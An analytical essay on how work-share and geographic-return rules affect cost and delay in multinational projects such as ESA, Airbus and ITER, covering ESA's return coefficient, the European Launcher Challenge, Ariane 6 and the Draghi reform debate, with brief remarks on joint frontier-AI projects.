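# Work-share rules and performance in multinational projects: Airbus, ESA, ITER and the case of frontier AI

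## Why states divide the work on joint projects

When several states pay for one large project, such as a rocket, an airliner or a fusion reactor, each usually wants some of the design and manufacturing done at home. A state's work-share is the part that goes to its firms or laboratories, and a work-share rule is any rule or bargain that ties that part to what the state pays, orders or owns. The alternative is merit-based procurement, in which the project awards contracts on price, quality and delivery, regardless of the bidder's nationality. The European Space Agency (ESA), the aircraft maker Airbus and the fusion project ITER all developed around work-share. Critics of all three have blamed it for late and expensive results, while defenders reply that the projects would not have existed without it.

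States build together because one state cannot afford the project alone. UNOOSA (2018), the UN's space office, quotes ESA's founding Convention, which describes the resources needed for space activity as beyond the means of any single European country. Building separately is also inefficient. Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending* treats Europe's production of three different combat aircraft, the Typhoon, the Rafale and the Gripen, as a sign of duplicated research and lost economies of scale.

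When states share the cost of a project, a parliament that funds a laboratory or factory abroad has to explain to its voters what they get for the money. Contracts with domestic firms are an easy answer because they bring jobs and train engineers in places a member of parliament can name. The economist Daniel Gros criticises work-share in *Europe Must Break With ‘Juste Retour’ to Scale up its Defence*, but he finds its political logic easy to understand: governments want visible returns for taxpayers and want to keep know-how in sectors they consider strategic.

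Technology can matter more to states than jobs. ITER's members contribute mostly components and very little cash. The ITER Organization says this lets industry in each member country learn to make the parts of a fusion reactor, and so prepare to build the prototype power plant that should follow. Members can also spend much of their contribution at home. *Fusion Energy* (2007), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put the planned American contribution to ITER's construction at $1.12 billion. About $487 million of that (44%) would buy components made in the United States, and only $203 million would go to the central organisation as cash.

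A promise of work can also be a condition for joining. The defence economist Keith Hartley observes that even states willing to buy weapons abroad have usually required some work for their own industry in return. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* similarly describes ESA's rule as a way to attract investment by guaranteeing that the money comes back as contracts. Eurospace represents the space industry, which receives those contracts, so it has an interest in arguing that nothing could easily replace the rule. The bargain over ITER's site is stronger evidence. Japan settled for the role of non-host, and in return, according to the European Commission, Europe undertook to pass to Japanese suppliers a part of its own contribution worth about 10% of the construction cost. Europe also promised to support a Japanese candidate for Director General.

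A parliament may object to a joint project even if it brings work to the country. The United States left ITER in 1999 after Congress complained that the technical basis was unsound, the cost too high and the machine too large. It returned in 2003, after the other participants had redesigned the machine to cost roughly half as much.

### Three organisations

ESA develops satellites, launchers and scientific missions for its European member states. Under its Convention (FCDO, 1981), all members take part in mandatory activities and contribute to fixed common costs, and they choose which optional programmes to join. ESA collects the money and places the contracts. Under its rule of geographic return, or juste retour, a state's firms receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the state pays. The Convention's *Annex V* (JAXA) defines a state's return coefficient as its share of the weighted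 value of all contracts divided by its share of contributions. The ideal coefficient is 1. A state that provides 10% of contributions and receives 9% of the weighted contract value has a coefficient of 0.9.

Airbus began in the late 1960s, when Europe's separate aircraft makers were struggling against Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France and Germany, and later Britain and Spain, backed a consortium of their national firms. According to *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), France handled avionics and final assembly, Germany made the fuselages, Britain the wings and Spain the tail sections. A single company later replaced the consortium.

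ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members signed the founding agreement in November 2006: the European Union (through Euratom, its atomic energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie* puts Europe's share at about 45.5% and that of each other member at 9.1%. Members supply about 90% of the total in kind, as finished components, buildings or services instead of cash. Each member has set up a Domestic Agency, with its own staff and budget, to buy and deliver its components.

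| | ESA | Airbus (the original consortium) | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member states, in cash | The partner firms, with state backing, and in the end the airlines | Seven members, about nine-tenths in kind |
| What is divided | The value of contracts, with more weight for technologically interesting work | Sections of the aircraft | Components, systems and buildings |
| Who chooses suppliers | ESA's Director General, within a policy that member states approve | Each national firm, for its own sections | Each member's Domestic Agency |
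| Who can order a design change | ESA, as the customer, by amending the contract | The partner firms, by agreement | The central organisation, but moving work needs the consent of the members concerned |
| Who bears an overrun | The states in the programme, unless the contract leaves it with the supplier | The partner firms, and the governments behind them | Each member for its own components; all members for central costs |

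ESA holds the money and can act as a customer, while ITER's central organisation receives parts that the members' Domestic Agencies have bought. Ina Backbier, one of ITER's project coordinators, described these agencies as partners "without a typical client/supplier relationship". The arrangement also makes ITER's total cost hard to calculate. Members' components account for more than 80% of it, and Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* reports that officials could give no precise total because each member is responsible for its own part.

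### How dividing the work can raise cost or delay

A work-share rule can weaken the choice of suppliers, duplicate capacity, add interfaces between teams, and slow down decisions when the design changes. These effects often occur together but have different remedies.

A buyer who must place a fixed part of the work in one country takes the best firm there, which may not be the best firm overall. *European Defence Industry Cooperation*, from the London defence institute RUSI, criticises the Eurofighter Typhoon's partner states for sourcing systems and subsystems to share the work equitably, with comparative advantage second. ESA's Convention allows for this conflict. Its aims, as listed in ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, include free competitive bidding except where that clashes with the agency's other industrial goals. A supplier with a guaranteed place is also hard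 to replace. GAO noted in 2007 that if an ITER member failed to deliver a part, the central organisation would have to find a vendor in another country and negotiate a rushed order at the defaulting member's expense, with no clear guidance on how to compensate the new vendor for its start-up costs.

Dividing the work by country does not always reduce efficiency, since a state's share may match what its firms already do well. Tan and colleagues credit Airbus's specialisation by country with adding to its efficiency.

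Members of a joint project sometimes duplicate work instead of specialising. Two factories that each make half a batch need two sets of tools and two rounds of qualification tests, and each gets less practice than one factory making the whole batch would. According to the ITER Organization, six of ITER's seven members make parts of its magnets, and five share the blanket, the system that lines the reactor's inner wall. The extra production lines add to the project's costs, but a member that joined to learn how to make magnets is paying largely to have its own line.

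An interface is a point where parts or software made by different teams must fit together. A simple count shows why more teams can mean more trouble. Each of *n* teams can pair up with *n* − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of teams, from 6 pairs with four teams to 21 with seven.

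The formula gives an upper bound on the number of pairs of teams that have to coordinate. The makers of an aircraft's tail and its nose may have little to settle with each other, and a central integrator can handle much of the coordination. If one of seven teams acts as the hub, six links are enough. ITER's conductors, the superconducting cables for one set of magnets, are an intermediate case. Six Domestic Agencies make them and deliver them to two winding lines, so there are at most twelve supply routes. The formula also leaves out how hard each pairing is, since one pair of teams may have hundreds of joints and cables to agree on. Any large project uses subcontractors, so a merit-based project has interfaces too, and only the extra interfaces that the work-share rule creates count against it.

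GAO reported in 2007 that ITER's central organisation had to assemble more than 10,000 parts from different countries. All seven members were to make tiles for the inside of the reactor, and ITER officials said a one-millimetre difference between tiles could significantly affect the scientific results. The members used two different building codes, and the organisation had not yet chosen between them.

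In a project with a prime contractor, a firm that answers for the whole system and manages the subcontractors, a design change means renegotiating some contracts. Under a work-share rule, it may also move work from one country to another, which reopens the deal that persuaded both to join. The ITER Agreement, which accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires the Council, the body of member representatives, to agree unanimously to any change in the total budget or the overall cost sharing. Moving a component from one member to another needs the consent of the members concerned, even if the shares stay the same. The Council normally meets twice a year, so changes that alter who does what or who pays risk a long wait. Many technical changes do neither, and the Council can fall back on a weighted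 vote where the Agreement does not require unanimity. The ITER Organization also adjusts the credit that members receive in its accounts when a change request alters their work.

### Delay, overrun and inefficiency

*Collaborative Defence Procurement*, a chapter on joint weapons programmes in Europe, reports that observers consider such programmes inefficient because of their large cost overruns and delays. But overruns and delays are measured against a plan, so they may reflect errors in the plan rather than inefficiency in the programme.

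A project's baseline is its approved scope, schedule and budget. A project is delayed if it finishes later than the baseline date, and it has a cost overrun if it spends more than the baseline budget. It is inefficient if someone could have produced the same thing with fewer resources. Suppose a satellite would cost €100 million under merit-based procurement, but the partners, knowing they will share out the work, budget €120 million and spend exactly that. The project has no overrun, but the partners have paid €20 million more than they had to. A well-run project can also exceed its budget if the budget was unrealistic from the start.

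GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) reports that the estimated cost of the American part of ITER had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006 and that its completion date had slipped by 20 years. One reason the US Department of Energy gave for the higher cost was that hardware estimates rose as engineers detailed the designs and requirements. Exceeding an early estimate based on an unfinished design is weak evidence of waste. A smaller contingency fund also makes the same final cost look like a larger overrun. ITER started with a fund of about 10% of its cost, whereas the department had allowed about 20% for the Spallation Neutron Source, a $1.4 billion physics facility that involved six of its own laboratories.

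The work-share premium is the extra cost of a project under a work-share rule, compared with the same project bought on merit. Judging the rule's efficiency means weighing this premium against the participation benefit, which is the money, markets and political commitment the project gains because members are promised work. For example, a project might cost €10 billion on merit and €11.5 billion with work-share, a premium of €1.5 billion. Four states will pay €3 billion each if they are promised work, but one of them will stay out otherwise. The rule then brings in €12 billion, which is enough, whereas the €9 billion available without it would not cover even the cheaper version. If the fourth state would have joined anyway, the partners have spent an extra €1.5 billion for no benefit. Most disputes about work-share are about whether members would have joined without it, which is difficult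 to settle because nobody can see the same project built under the other rule.

Proposals for joint AI development raise the same question with larger sums. Their intended members are mostly middle powers, states with substantial talent or resources but without the scale of the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that relying on American or Chinese systems would leave these states exposed to decisions made elsewhere. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) guesses that a project to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of its time, would cost about $500 billion over four years, including some $80 billion to keep political support. He expects some treasuries to want the money for compute,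 the chips and data centres that train and run the models, to be spent locally. Tan and colleagues oppose permanent national quotas in a joint AI company because they fear governments would favour their own firms. Such a company could face the same participation problem as earlier projects, since parliaments might not pay for it without a promise of work.

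## How ESA's geographic-return rule works

Before ESA existed, European governments tried to build a rocket by giving each country a piece of it. Six European states and Australia set up the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) in the early 1960s. Britain turned a cancelled missile into the first stage of ELDO's rocket, Europa. France built the second stage and West Germany the third. Italy made the test satellites, Belgium the ground guidance station and the Netherlands the telemetry links, while Australia provided the launch site.

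Europa never put a satellite into orbit. The British stage worked well in early tests, but the French stage failed on both flights in 1967 and the German stage failed in 1968 and 1969. In 1970 all three stages fired, but the nose fairing did not come off, so the rocket was too heavy to reach orbit. On the last flight, in November 1971, the guidance system failed and the rocket exploded. New rockets often fail, so these losses alone do not prove that dividing the work was the mistake. But ELDO was poorly organized to correct the faults. No prime contractor was responsible for the whole rocket. Each government awarded the contracts for its stage to its own firms, so ELDO's secretariat had little control over the companies whose equipment had to fit together.

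The member states abandoned Europa in 1973. In 1975 they signed the Convention of a new agency, ESA, which took over the work of ELDO and of ESRO, its sister organisation for scientific satellites. ESA places its contracts itself. France paid most of the cost of ESA's first launcher, Ariane, and the French space agency, CNES, managed the whole project. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979.

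ESA's founders kept the idea that a state should get work in return for its money, which ESA says its predecessors had already applied. Each of the main partners in the Europa rocket had its own stage to build. An ESA member instead has a claim to a share of the total value of the agency's contracts, so a country that builds little of a rocket can make up for it by building instruments for a satellite.

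### The return coefficient

Annex V of the ESA Convention, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces in its collection of space law, sets the rule out in detail. As a formula:

return coefficient = (the state's weighted contracts ÷ all members' weighted contracts) ÷ (the state's contributions ÷ all contributions)

ESA's Council, in which every member state has a seat, sets the weights according to how technologically interesting the work is. Suppose that designing a radar has a weight of 1 and building a test hall has a weight of 0.5 (both figures are invented). A €10 million contract then adds €10 million to a state's account if it is for the radar and €5 million if it is for the hall. A large contract can carry several weights, one for each kind of work in it. Without weights, ESA could satisfy a small member with construction work while the larger members' firms kept the engineering.

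A state that pays 20% of contributions and whose firms win €0.9 billion of €5 billion in weighted contracts has 18% of the work, so its coefficient is 0.18 ÷ 0.20 = 0.90. To reach 0.95, it needs 19% of the work. If the total stays at €5 billion, that is €0.95 billion, so €50 million of weighted work has to move there from other countries. ESA could instead place new contracts in the state without taking any from the others, but this would also raise the total, so reaching 0.95 would take about €62 million of new weighted work.

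The effect on the other members depends on who gives up the €50 million. Together they pay 80% and have €4.1 billion of the work, a combined coefficient of 1.025. Losing €50 million would lower that to about 1.01, and if they shared the loss, none of them would notice much. But if it all came from one state that pays 2% and has exactly the €100 million of work it is due, that state's coefficient would fall from 1 to 0.5. A small state's return can depend on one or two contracts, so a fair result in any single year would be very hard to achieve, and ESA counts over several years.

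Both sets of shares in the formula add up to 100%, so the average of all the coefficients, weighted by what each state pays, is always 1. If one state is above 1, another must be below it. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that ESA in practice achieves a ratio of between 0.9 and 0.95 for all member states over five years, but under the formula in Annex V they cannot all be below 1 at once. The range makes sense if it describes a minimum that every state reaches, or if it compares the money a state gets back with the money it pays in. The second ratio would be below 1 because, as Eurospace points out, ESA deducts its management costs before the rest returns as contracts.

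### The guaranteed minimum

ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter. Annex V also provides for a formal review every three years, which uses cumulative figures so that a good year can offset a bad one. Annex V set a lower limit of 0.8 for the first three-year period. The Council may change the limit at each review but cannot set it below 0.8. Under the original limit, the state in the example, with a coefficient of 0.90, would have had no claim to more work.

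Members have since asked for higher returns. According to ESA, the main rule since a March 1997 ministerial meeting has been that each country must reach a set coefficient, such as 0.98, by the end of a given period. *Times of change for European space institutions* (Lenz, 2024) puts the goal at around 0.93, measured over roughly five years. A goal of 0.93 would leave the state in the example €30 million short.

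If a state falls below the limit at a formal review, the Director General must propose ways to correct the imbalance within a year, but the state does not get a refund. These first proposals must follow ESA's normal rules for placing contracts. If the imbalance remains after that year, the Director General must make new proposals in which correcting it takes precedence over those rules. ESA could then pass over the bidder that its normal procedure would have chosen. By then the state may have waited several years, because formal reviews happen only every three years and the first attempt at a remedy takes another year.

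Annex V also protects firms in countries that already have plenty of work. ESA can steer work towards a country that is short of it, but it needs the agreement of a company's home state to bar that company from competing in a field for reasons of industrial policy.

A state can have an adequate overall coefficient and still receive a poor mix of work, so the Council looks separately at categories such as advanced research and development. Lenz describes an adjusted coefficient that gives countries with less-developed space industries more contracts relative to what they pay, and says ESA may design contracts around what those countries' firms can do.

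### Mandatory and optional programmes

ESA's members pay for its mandatory activities, which include the science programme and the agency's general running costs, according to national income. A government unhappy with its return from these activities cannot respond by paying less. But each state decides how much, if anything, to contribute to the optional programmes in fields such as launchers, Earth observation and navigation.

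Governments make these decisions at ministerial meetings, usually every three years. ESA (2025) announced a record €22.3 billion at the meeting in Bremen in November 2025, 17% more than in 2022 after inflation. The ministers also agreed to raise the science budget by 3.5% a year above inflation.

Governments can choose to fund the optional programmes in which their firms are likely to win work. Under Annex V, ESA gives preference to firms from its member states in all contracts, and within an optional programme it gives particular preference to firms whose governments have subscribed. A subscription therefore improves a firm's chances and also raises the amount of work its country is due. A company whose government has not subscribed is at a disadvantage even if it makes the best component.

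The original participants in an optional programme can exclude it from the overall return coefficient if they all agree. Otherwise its contracts and contributions count towards the coefficient, and ESA may also set return targets for the programme itself. These extra targets make it harder to offset a shortfall in one programme with a surplus in another.

### From subscription to subcontract

Nationality matters at almost every stage of an ESA contract. Suppose four states subscribe to an optional weather satellite programme, and the smallest contributor pays 10% of the cost. Its government expects about a tenth of the work, but the country has no firm that could build a whole satellite, so its return will have to come from subcontracts.

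ESA starts planning for geographic return before any company bids. For contracts above a certain value, or ones that might conflict with the agency's industrial policy, the Director General first asks the Council to approve how ESA will buy. Members can object at this point if they see little in the plan for their own industry. ESA then invites tenders. It says many of its invitations contain specific subcontracting requirements that bidders must follow carefully. It also reserves some contracts for small and medium-sized firms, or considers their inclusion in a team when judging bids.

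A company bidding to be the satellite's prime contractor now needs a team that is good enough to win and includes firms from the right countries. If the smallest contributing country has only one capable antenna maker, that firm has a strong bargaining position, because every bidder may need it.

To determine which country a company belongs to, ESA considers where it has its registered office, where it takes decisions and does research, and where it will carry out the work. Opening an office in a country is not enough. The Council settles doubtful cases. Before the euro, ESA officials also had to check that the currency of payment matched the country where the work was really done.

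ESA evaluates the bids, and the Director General normally awards the contract without going back to the Council. If the evaluation points to a company whose selection would go against the Council's instructions or general policy, the Director General must explain why a deviation is necessary and whether another choice would also be acceptable, and the Council decides. Nationality therefore mostly influences contracts earlier, through the terms of the tender and the prime contractor's choice of partners, which is less visible than a government overruling an evaluation.

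The prime contractor then has to manage the team. Lenz says that much of the extra cost, time and complexity falls on the established primes, which have to work with smaller and sometimes less experienced partners. He is not surprised that some primes criticise the rule. They would also gain from more freedom to choose suppliers, and some of the partners they complain about could become their competitors.

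Finally, the satellite's contracts enter the quarterly calculation. If the antenna maker's country is still short of work, ESA can look for opportunities in other contracts. Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* (2024) puts the number of contracts at around 1,600 a year, worth a reported $6.3 billion, or slightly less than $4 million each on average. Having so many contracts makes the coefficient easier to correct, but ESA has to keep track of them all. Eurospace lists the size of ESA's control mechanism among the rule's main drawbacks.

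### Reforms from 2024 to 2026

Pressure to change the rule grew in 2024, after delays to the Ariane 6 rocket and a critical report for the EU by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Proposals included counting returns over longer periods, keeping the rule for only some of ESA's work, and phasing it out. Gili and Rosazza Boneitin (2025), in *The European and Italian Space Ecosystems*, note that the Letta report on the EU's single market favoured restricting the rule to research, science and pre-commercial activities.

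ESA's members gave the question to a task force of government, industry and agency representatives, known as the Tiger Team, which presented its results to the Council in December 2024. The team wanted to keep geographic return but simplify it. According to European Spaceflight, it recommended fewer "return lines", the separate headings under which ESA tracks return, and broader programmes with more flexible budgets. ESA could then more easily offset a country's shortfall on one project with work on another. The Director General, Josef Aschbacher, said that the members had confirmed the rule's importance and that dropping it was not under consideration.

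ESA planned to put a revised geographic-return policy to a vote at the ministerial meeting in November 2025. It is unclear whether the ministers adopted it. In its announcement after the meeting, ESA listed two resolutions, a general one on Europe's future in space and one on funding for the mandatory activities, and did not mention geographic return. The ministers did fund the European Launcher Challenge, a competition for new rocket companies that ESA had designed around a different way of matching money to work, and ESA signed the first contracts under it in 2026. ESA's summary of its October 2026 Council meeting covers exploration, relations with the EU and new appointments, but no change to the general rule (ESA, 2026).

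### Fair contribution

ESA calls the new approach "fair contribution". Payload's *ESA Launches its Launcher Challenge* describes it as the reverse of geographic return: ESA first holds the competition and picks the best proposals, and member states then contribute according to how their companies did. Under the traditional rule, ESA steers contracts to match the states' contributions.

If the prime contractor on a €200 million contract does €120 million of the work at home and buys €50 million from a firm in a second country and €30 million from one in a third, the three governments then pay 60%, 25% and 15%. Each gets a coefficient of 1 on this contract, and the contractor has chosen its suppliers freely. In European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*, Toni Tolker-Nielsen, then ESA's director of space transportation, described the aim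 in similar terms, with companies free to form teams according to the programme's needs and contributions adjusted to keep the return balanced.

The arrangement works only if the second and third governments agree to pay. They may not have planned to support this rocket, but they are asked to fund it because their firms won work on it. If one refuses, the others can pay for work done abroad, or the prime can find a new supplier. In *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*, de Selding reports that ESA planned for the second possibility by letting primes build their best team regardless of nationality and change subcontractors later if needed. Nationality would then still affect the choice of suppliers, but at a later stage, when changing them may be more disruptive. Some in the industry already doubted that governments would accept the approach.

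### The European Launcher Challenge

The Challenge also changed what ESA buys. ESA used to commission a rocket and act as its design authority. For the Challenge, ESA describes itself as a customer that provides funding and stability without defining how the launch service should perform. Component A of the funding pays for launches between 2026 and 2030. Component B helps companies demonstrate an upgraded rocket that can carry more, with private investors covering at least 40% of the cost. ESA's *European Launcher Challenge* (2025) gives a target of €169 million per company for both components together.

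ESA opened the competition in March 2025 and in July shortlisted five companies based on their technical and business maturity, the public missions they planned to serve and their compliance with the procurement rules. The companies were Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg (RFA) from Germany, PLD Space from Spain, MaiaSpace from France and Orbex from Britain. ESA then asked their home governments how much they would pay. The governments committed money in November, before ESA received and evaluated the final proposals in 2026 and before any company had won a contract.

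The table compares the funding governments assigned to each company with contract values. The funding figures come from European Spaceflight's *Over €900 Million Committed to European Launcher Challenge*, and the contract values come from ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026).

| Company | From its home state (€m) | From other states (€m) | Contract signed in 2026 (€m) |
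|---|---|---|---|
| RFA | 180.5 (Germany) | 10.0 | 186.9 |
| Isar Aerospace | 176.9 (Germany) | 28.8 | 197.8 |
| PLD Space | 169.0 (Spain) | 0.1 | 158.9 |
| MaiaSpace | 179.0 (France) | 5.3 | Not signed by mid-November |
| Orbex | 21.7 (Britain) | 13.2 | None |

Governments assigned about €784 million to particular companies, about 93% of it to companies based in their own countries. France and Spain funded only their own companies. There was also a national reason for much of the rest. Norway assigned €25 million to Isar, which launches from a Norwegian spaceport, and Britain gave €10 million to RFA, which plans to launch from Shetland. Italy, one of ESA's largest contributors, is not listed among the subscribers, and its own rocket maker, Avio, was not on the shortlist.

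Fair contribution thus removed the need to find work for countries without a strong bidder, but it left companies dependent on their own governments. A good proposal may go unfunded if the company's government cannot or will not pay. ESA's target of €169 million per company did not even out the differences, and both German contracts exceed it.

Countries subscribed before the final contracts, which also left some money without a use. Britain committed €144 million but left €112 million unassigned, and smaller unassigned sums from four other countries brought the total to about €118 million. ISS Tracker's *Some European Launcher Challenge funding remains in limbo* adds that one of the five selected companies has since ceased to exist. This must be Orbex, because ESA has signed with three of the others and is still negotiating with MaiaSpace. France had put its whole €179 million into launch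 services, and Parsonson (2026) reports in *ESA Explains Delay in Signing MaiaSpace Launcher Challenge Contract* that MaiaSpace's preference for launch service contracts has complicated the talks.

The three signed contracts still depend on each company reaching orbit before 2028. ESA has also chosen a fairly easy case for its new approach, because each bidder was a single company with an obvious home government to ask for money. Advanced Television reported in 2024 that ESA meant to extend the approach to satellites for its scientific and governmental missions. A large satellite may have suppliers in a dozen countries, and ESA would need most of their governments to accept a bill whose size they could not know until the competition ended.

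## What geographic return costs ESA and what it pays for

ESA's recent reforms loosen geographic return but keep it. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, published on 9 September 2024, recommended that ESA abolish it. European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy* lists this among the report's short-term recommendations, along with a single European market for space and a preference for European suppliers.

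Draghi accepted that the rule had once been useful. The promise of contracts had persuaded governments to commit large sums to common programmes, and firms in more countries had learned to build space hardware. But he thought the rule was increasingly outdated, especially for launchers and telecommunications satellites. He made the usual objections to work-share: it complicates supply chains, duplicates factories in a market too small to keep them all busy, may keep money from the most competitive firms, and makes suppliers hard to replace.

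Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024) reports that people often blame manufacturing delays on having to choose subcontractors from a specific country. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Space industry*, an Italian commentary that supports Draghi, objects that geographic return prevents ESA from choosing the cheapest supplier.

Neither Draghi nor the think tanks that responded to him put a number on these costs. *Building a European Competitive Edge in Space* (Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Brussels think tank CEPS, comes closest to a measurement. It gives ESA's average time to process a contract as about 33 weeks, compared with 18 for NASA. The report treats slow procurement as a separate problem from geographic return, so it is unclear how much of the 15-week difference is due to the rule. A proper estimate of the work-share premium would need the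 prices that prime contractors could have got from suppliers they were not free to choose, and firms have little reason to publish those.

Critics also point to the European space industry's decline, but geographic return cannot by itself explain it. The industry's sales fell from €8.6 billion in 2021 to €8.3 billion in 2022, mostly because of launchers and satellite applications. Des Dorides and colleagues put Europe's share of the world market for building and launching spacecraft at 21% in 2008, 15% in 2018 and 10% in 2023. Yet the rule has been in place since 1975, and European industry once held about 40% of the world market for heavy launchers and satellites under it. The rule may do more harm now than it did then, because being slow to replace suppliers matters more against a faster competitor such as SpaceX, the American launch company. If so, the damage should be greatest in launchers.

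### The money that ESA could lose

The main defence of geographic return is that governments would contribute less to ESA without it. The European Space Policy Institute (ESPI), a research institute in Vienna that ESA helped to found, makes this case in its 2024 paper *The Draghi Report*, arguing that Draghi did not adequately address the risk of losing member states' money. ESPI also thinks that having suppliers in many countries makes Europe less vulnerable if one supplier fails, a possible benefit of the duplication that Draghi criticised.

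In *Director's Perspective*, ESPI's director Moeller (2024) points out that more than 80% of public space funding in Europe is national, and calls it "rather simplistic" to remove geographic return, which brings this money into ESA, without a plan for significant new EU funding. Draghi proposed ending geographic return in the short term and creating an EU space fund in the medium term, so ESA could lose national money before anything replaced it.

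The risk is probably greatest in countries with small space industries. The Space Review calls geographic return a major incentive for them to belong to ESA, and doubts that they would keep paying if the contracts went to more competitive countries. France, Europe's largest space power, has the opposite interest because its firms would probably do well in open competition, and de Selding notes that it regularly criticizes the rule.

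Opinion in Italy is divided. Di Pippo, a professor at SDA Bocconi in Milan who used to run ESA's human spaceflight programme, disagrees with the commentary in Il Sole 24 Ore. In *Space Economy and strategic autonomy*, she argues that geographic return has given governments enough trust in one another to keep paying for expensive and risky programmes over many years. She does not rule out change, but wants it to be gradual and to keep helping countries whose industries are still growing.

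A simple calculation shows how large a loss of funding ESA could afford. Let *p* be the work-share premium, as a fraction of what the work would cost on merit, and let *d* be the fraction of contributions that governments would withdraw if ESA dropped the rule. With the rule, contributions of *M* buy work that would cost *M*/(1 + *p*) on merit. Without it, ESA has *M*(1 − *d*) to spend, and each euro buys a full euro's worth. Dropping the rule therefore gets more work done only if

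*d* < *p*/(1 + *p*).

If geographic return adds a 10% premium to ESA's costs, ESA could drop the rule, lose about 9% of its contributions and still buy the same amount of work. If the premium is 25%, it could lose 20%. According to ESPI, national contributions to ESA were about €4.6 billion in 2022, so these limits are roughly €0.4 billion and €0.9 billion a year. *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* (Bryan, Coringrato and colleagues, 2025) puts Britain's share of the subscriptions made in 2022 at 11.2%. At a 10% premium, losing one member of Britain's size would cancel the whole gain from dropping the rule.

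The calculation assumes that all the work is equally useful and ignores any value in having more countries able to build spacecraft. Some countries, such as France, might also pay more into an agency that bought on merit. But the calculation shows why the two sides don't address each other's arguments. Draghi's argument depends on *p* and ESPI's on *d*, and neither side estimated either number.

Eurospace and CEPS take positions between the two. Eurospace describes the reform as a "delicate balance" between leaner procurement and the investments of member states, particularly the newer space nations. For CEPS, Des Dorides and colleagues accept that the rule secured political cohesion and a great deal of money, but say it now perpetuates fragmentation. They recommend a gradual move to merit-based contracts. In the meantime, they suggest, ESA could try out fair contribution, let governments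 move money between programmes in the same field, or calculate returns over whole fields instead of single programmes. They also want the EU's own space agency to take over running systems such as Galileo from ESA. Des Dorides used to head that agency, so he is not a neutral judge of how to divide work between the two agencies.

### Ariane 6

ESA's ministers approved the Ariane 6 rocket in December 2014 and expected it to fly in 2020. It first flew on 9 July 2024, after development that cost about €4 billion. Firms in 13 countries build it. In 2023, governments agreed to support its operation with up to €340 million a year, and industry promised in return to cut its costs.

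Draghi blamed Europe's failure to keep up in launchers on complex decision-making, geographic return and the lack of a preference for European rockets, but did not say how much each contributed. Ariane 6 is also a less typical product of geographic return than its spread across 13 countries suggests. Oxera's *Moonshots and market failures* says that ESA moved away from the rule for this rocket and opened its tenders to more suppliers to match the costs of SpaceX's Falcon 9. If so, suppliers in some of those countries may have won their work on merit.

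The delay looks less unusual next to other large rockets of the same generation, none of which had to satisfy a multinational work-share rule.

| Rocket | Who builds it | First flight planned for | First flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 6 | Firms in 13 European countries | 2020 | July 2024 |
| H3 | Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Japan | 2020 | March 2023 |
| Vulcan | United Launch Alliance, United States | 2019 | January 2024 |
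| New Glenn | Blue Origin, United States | 2020 | January 2025 |

The H3 also failed on its first flight. Vulcan had to wait for engines from Blue Origin, even though its maker chose its own suppliers. Four rockets are a small sample, and the work split may have delayed Ariane 6 somewhat. But new rockets are often four years late, so the work split isn't needed to explain the delay.

According to FlightGlobal's *Calls made for flexibility and reduced political interference in space contracts*, Italy paid for 70% of the programme for Vega, Europe's smaller rocket, and Italian companies received the largest contracts. Even with the work concentrated in one country, the improved version, Vega C, failed on its second flight in December 2022 and did not fly again for two years.

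Much of Ariane 6's cost comes from the technical choice to build a rocket that is used only once, while the first stage of a Falcon 9 lands and flies again. SpaceX first landed one in December 2015, a year after ESA's ministers had approved Ariane 6. Work-share may have made reuse less attractive in Europe, since a rocket that flies ten times needs far fewer new stages, and governments that had paid for factories expected them to have work. But even a single-country builder would have hesitated to develop a reusable rocket for a handful of launches a year, because so few flights would have made it hard to recover the extra development cost.

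The price of a launch also depends on how many rockets a provider flies. SpaceX flew its Falcon rockets more than 130 times in 2024, and Ariane 6 flew once. Draghi's report puts demand from European public bodies at about 1% of the world launch market. It estimates that about 70% of the market is closed to outsiders because countries or companies use their own rockets, and that other launch providers have already signed contracts for much of the rest.

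A launch company has to pay for its factories, launch site and engineers even in a year with few flights. If governments paid the full €340 million in a year, the support would come to €85 million per launch with four launches and €34 million with ten. Choosing suppliers on merit could also lower costs, but it would not create customers. A duplicate factory also adds more to the cost of each rocket when few are built. Eurospace's *From pad to orbit* says the industry struggles to reach the scale and launch rate it needs, and asks for changes in how European public bodies buy launches. Eurospace's members would receive the extra orders, but the arithmetic supports their point about launch rate.

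Ariane 6 therefore only partly supports Draghi's argument. The work split probably raised the price and may have discouraged a reusable design, but ending the split would still have left Europe with a single-use rocket and a small home market.

### Galileo and IRIS²

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, looks like a natural test of procurement without geographic return, because the EU pays for it and EU procurement rules apply. ESA designs the system and buys the satellites on the EU's behalf, so the same agency buys with geographic return for its own programmes and without it for Galileo.

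However, ESA's member states paid for part of Galileo's development, and Des Dorides and colleagues note that national agencies supported the return of work to their industries. FlightGlobal reports that the programme was meant to involve a competitive tender. François Auque, then head of the manufacturer EADS Space, wanted work to go to countries according to their specialisation and capability, but said geographic return was something "we can't completely escape".

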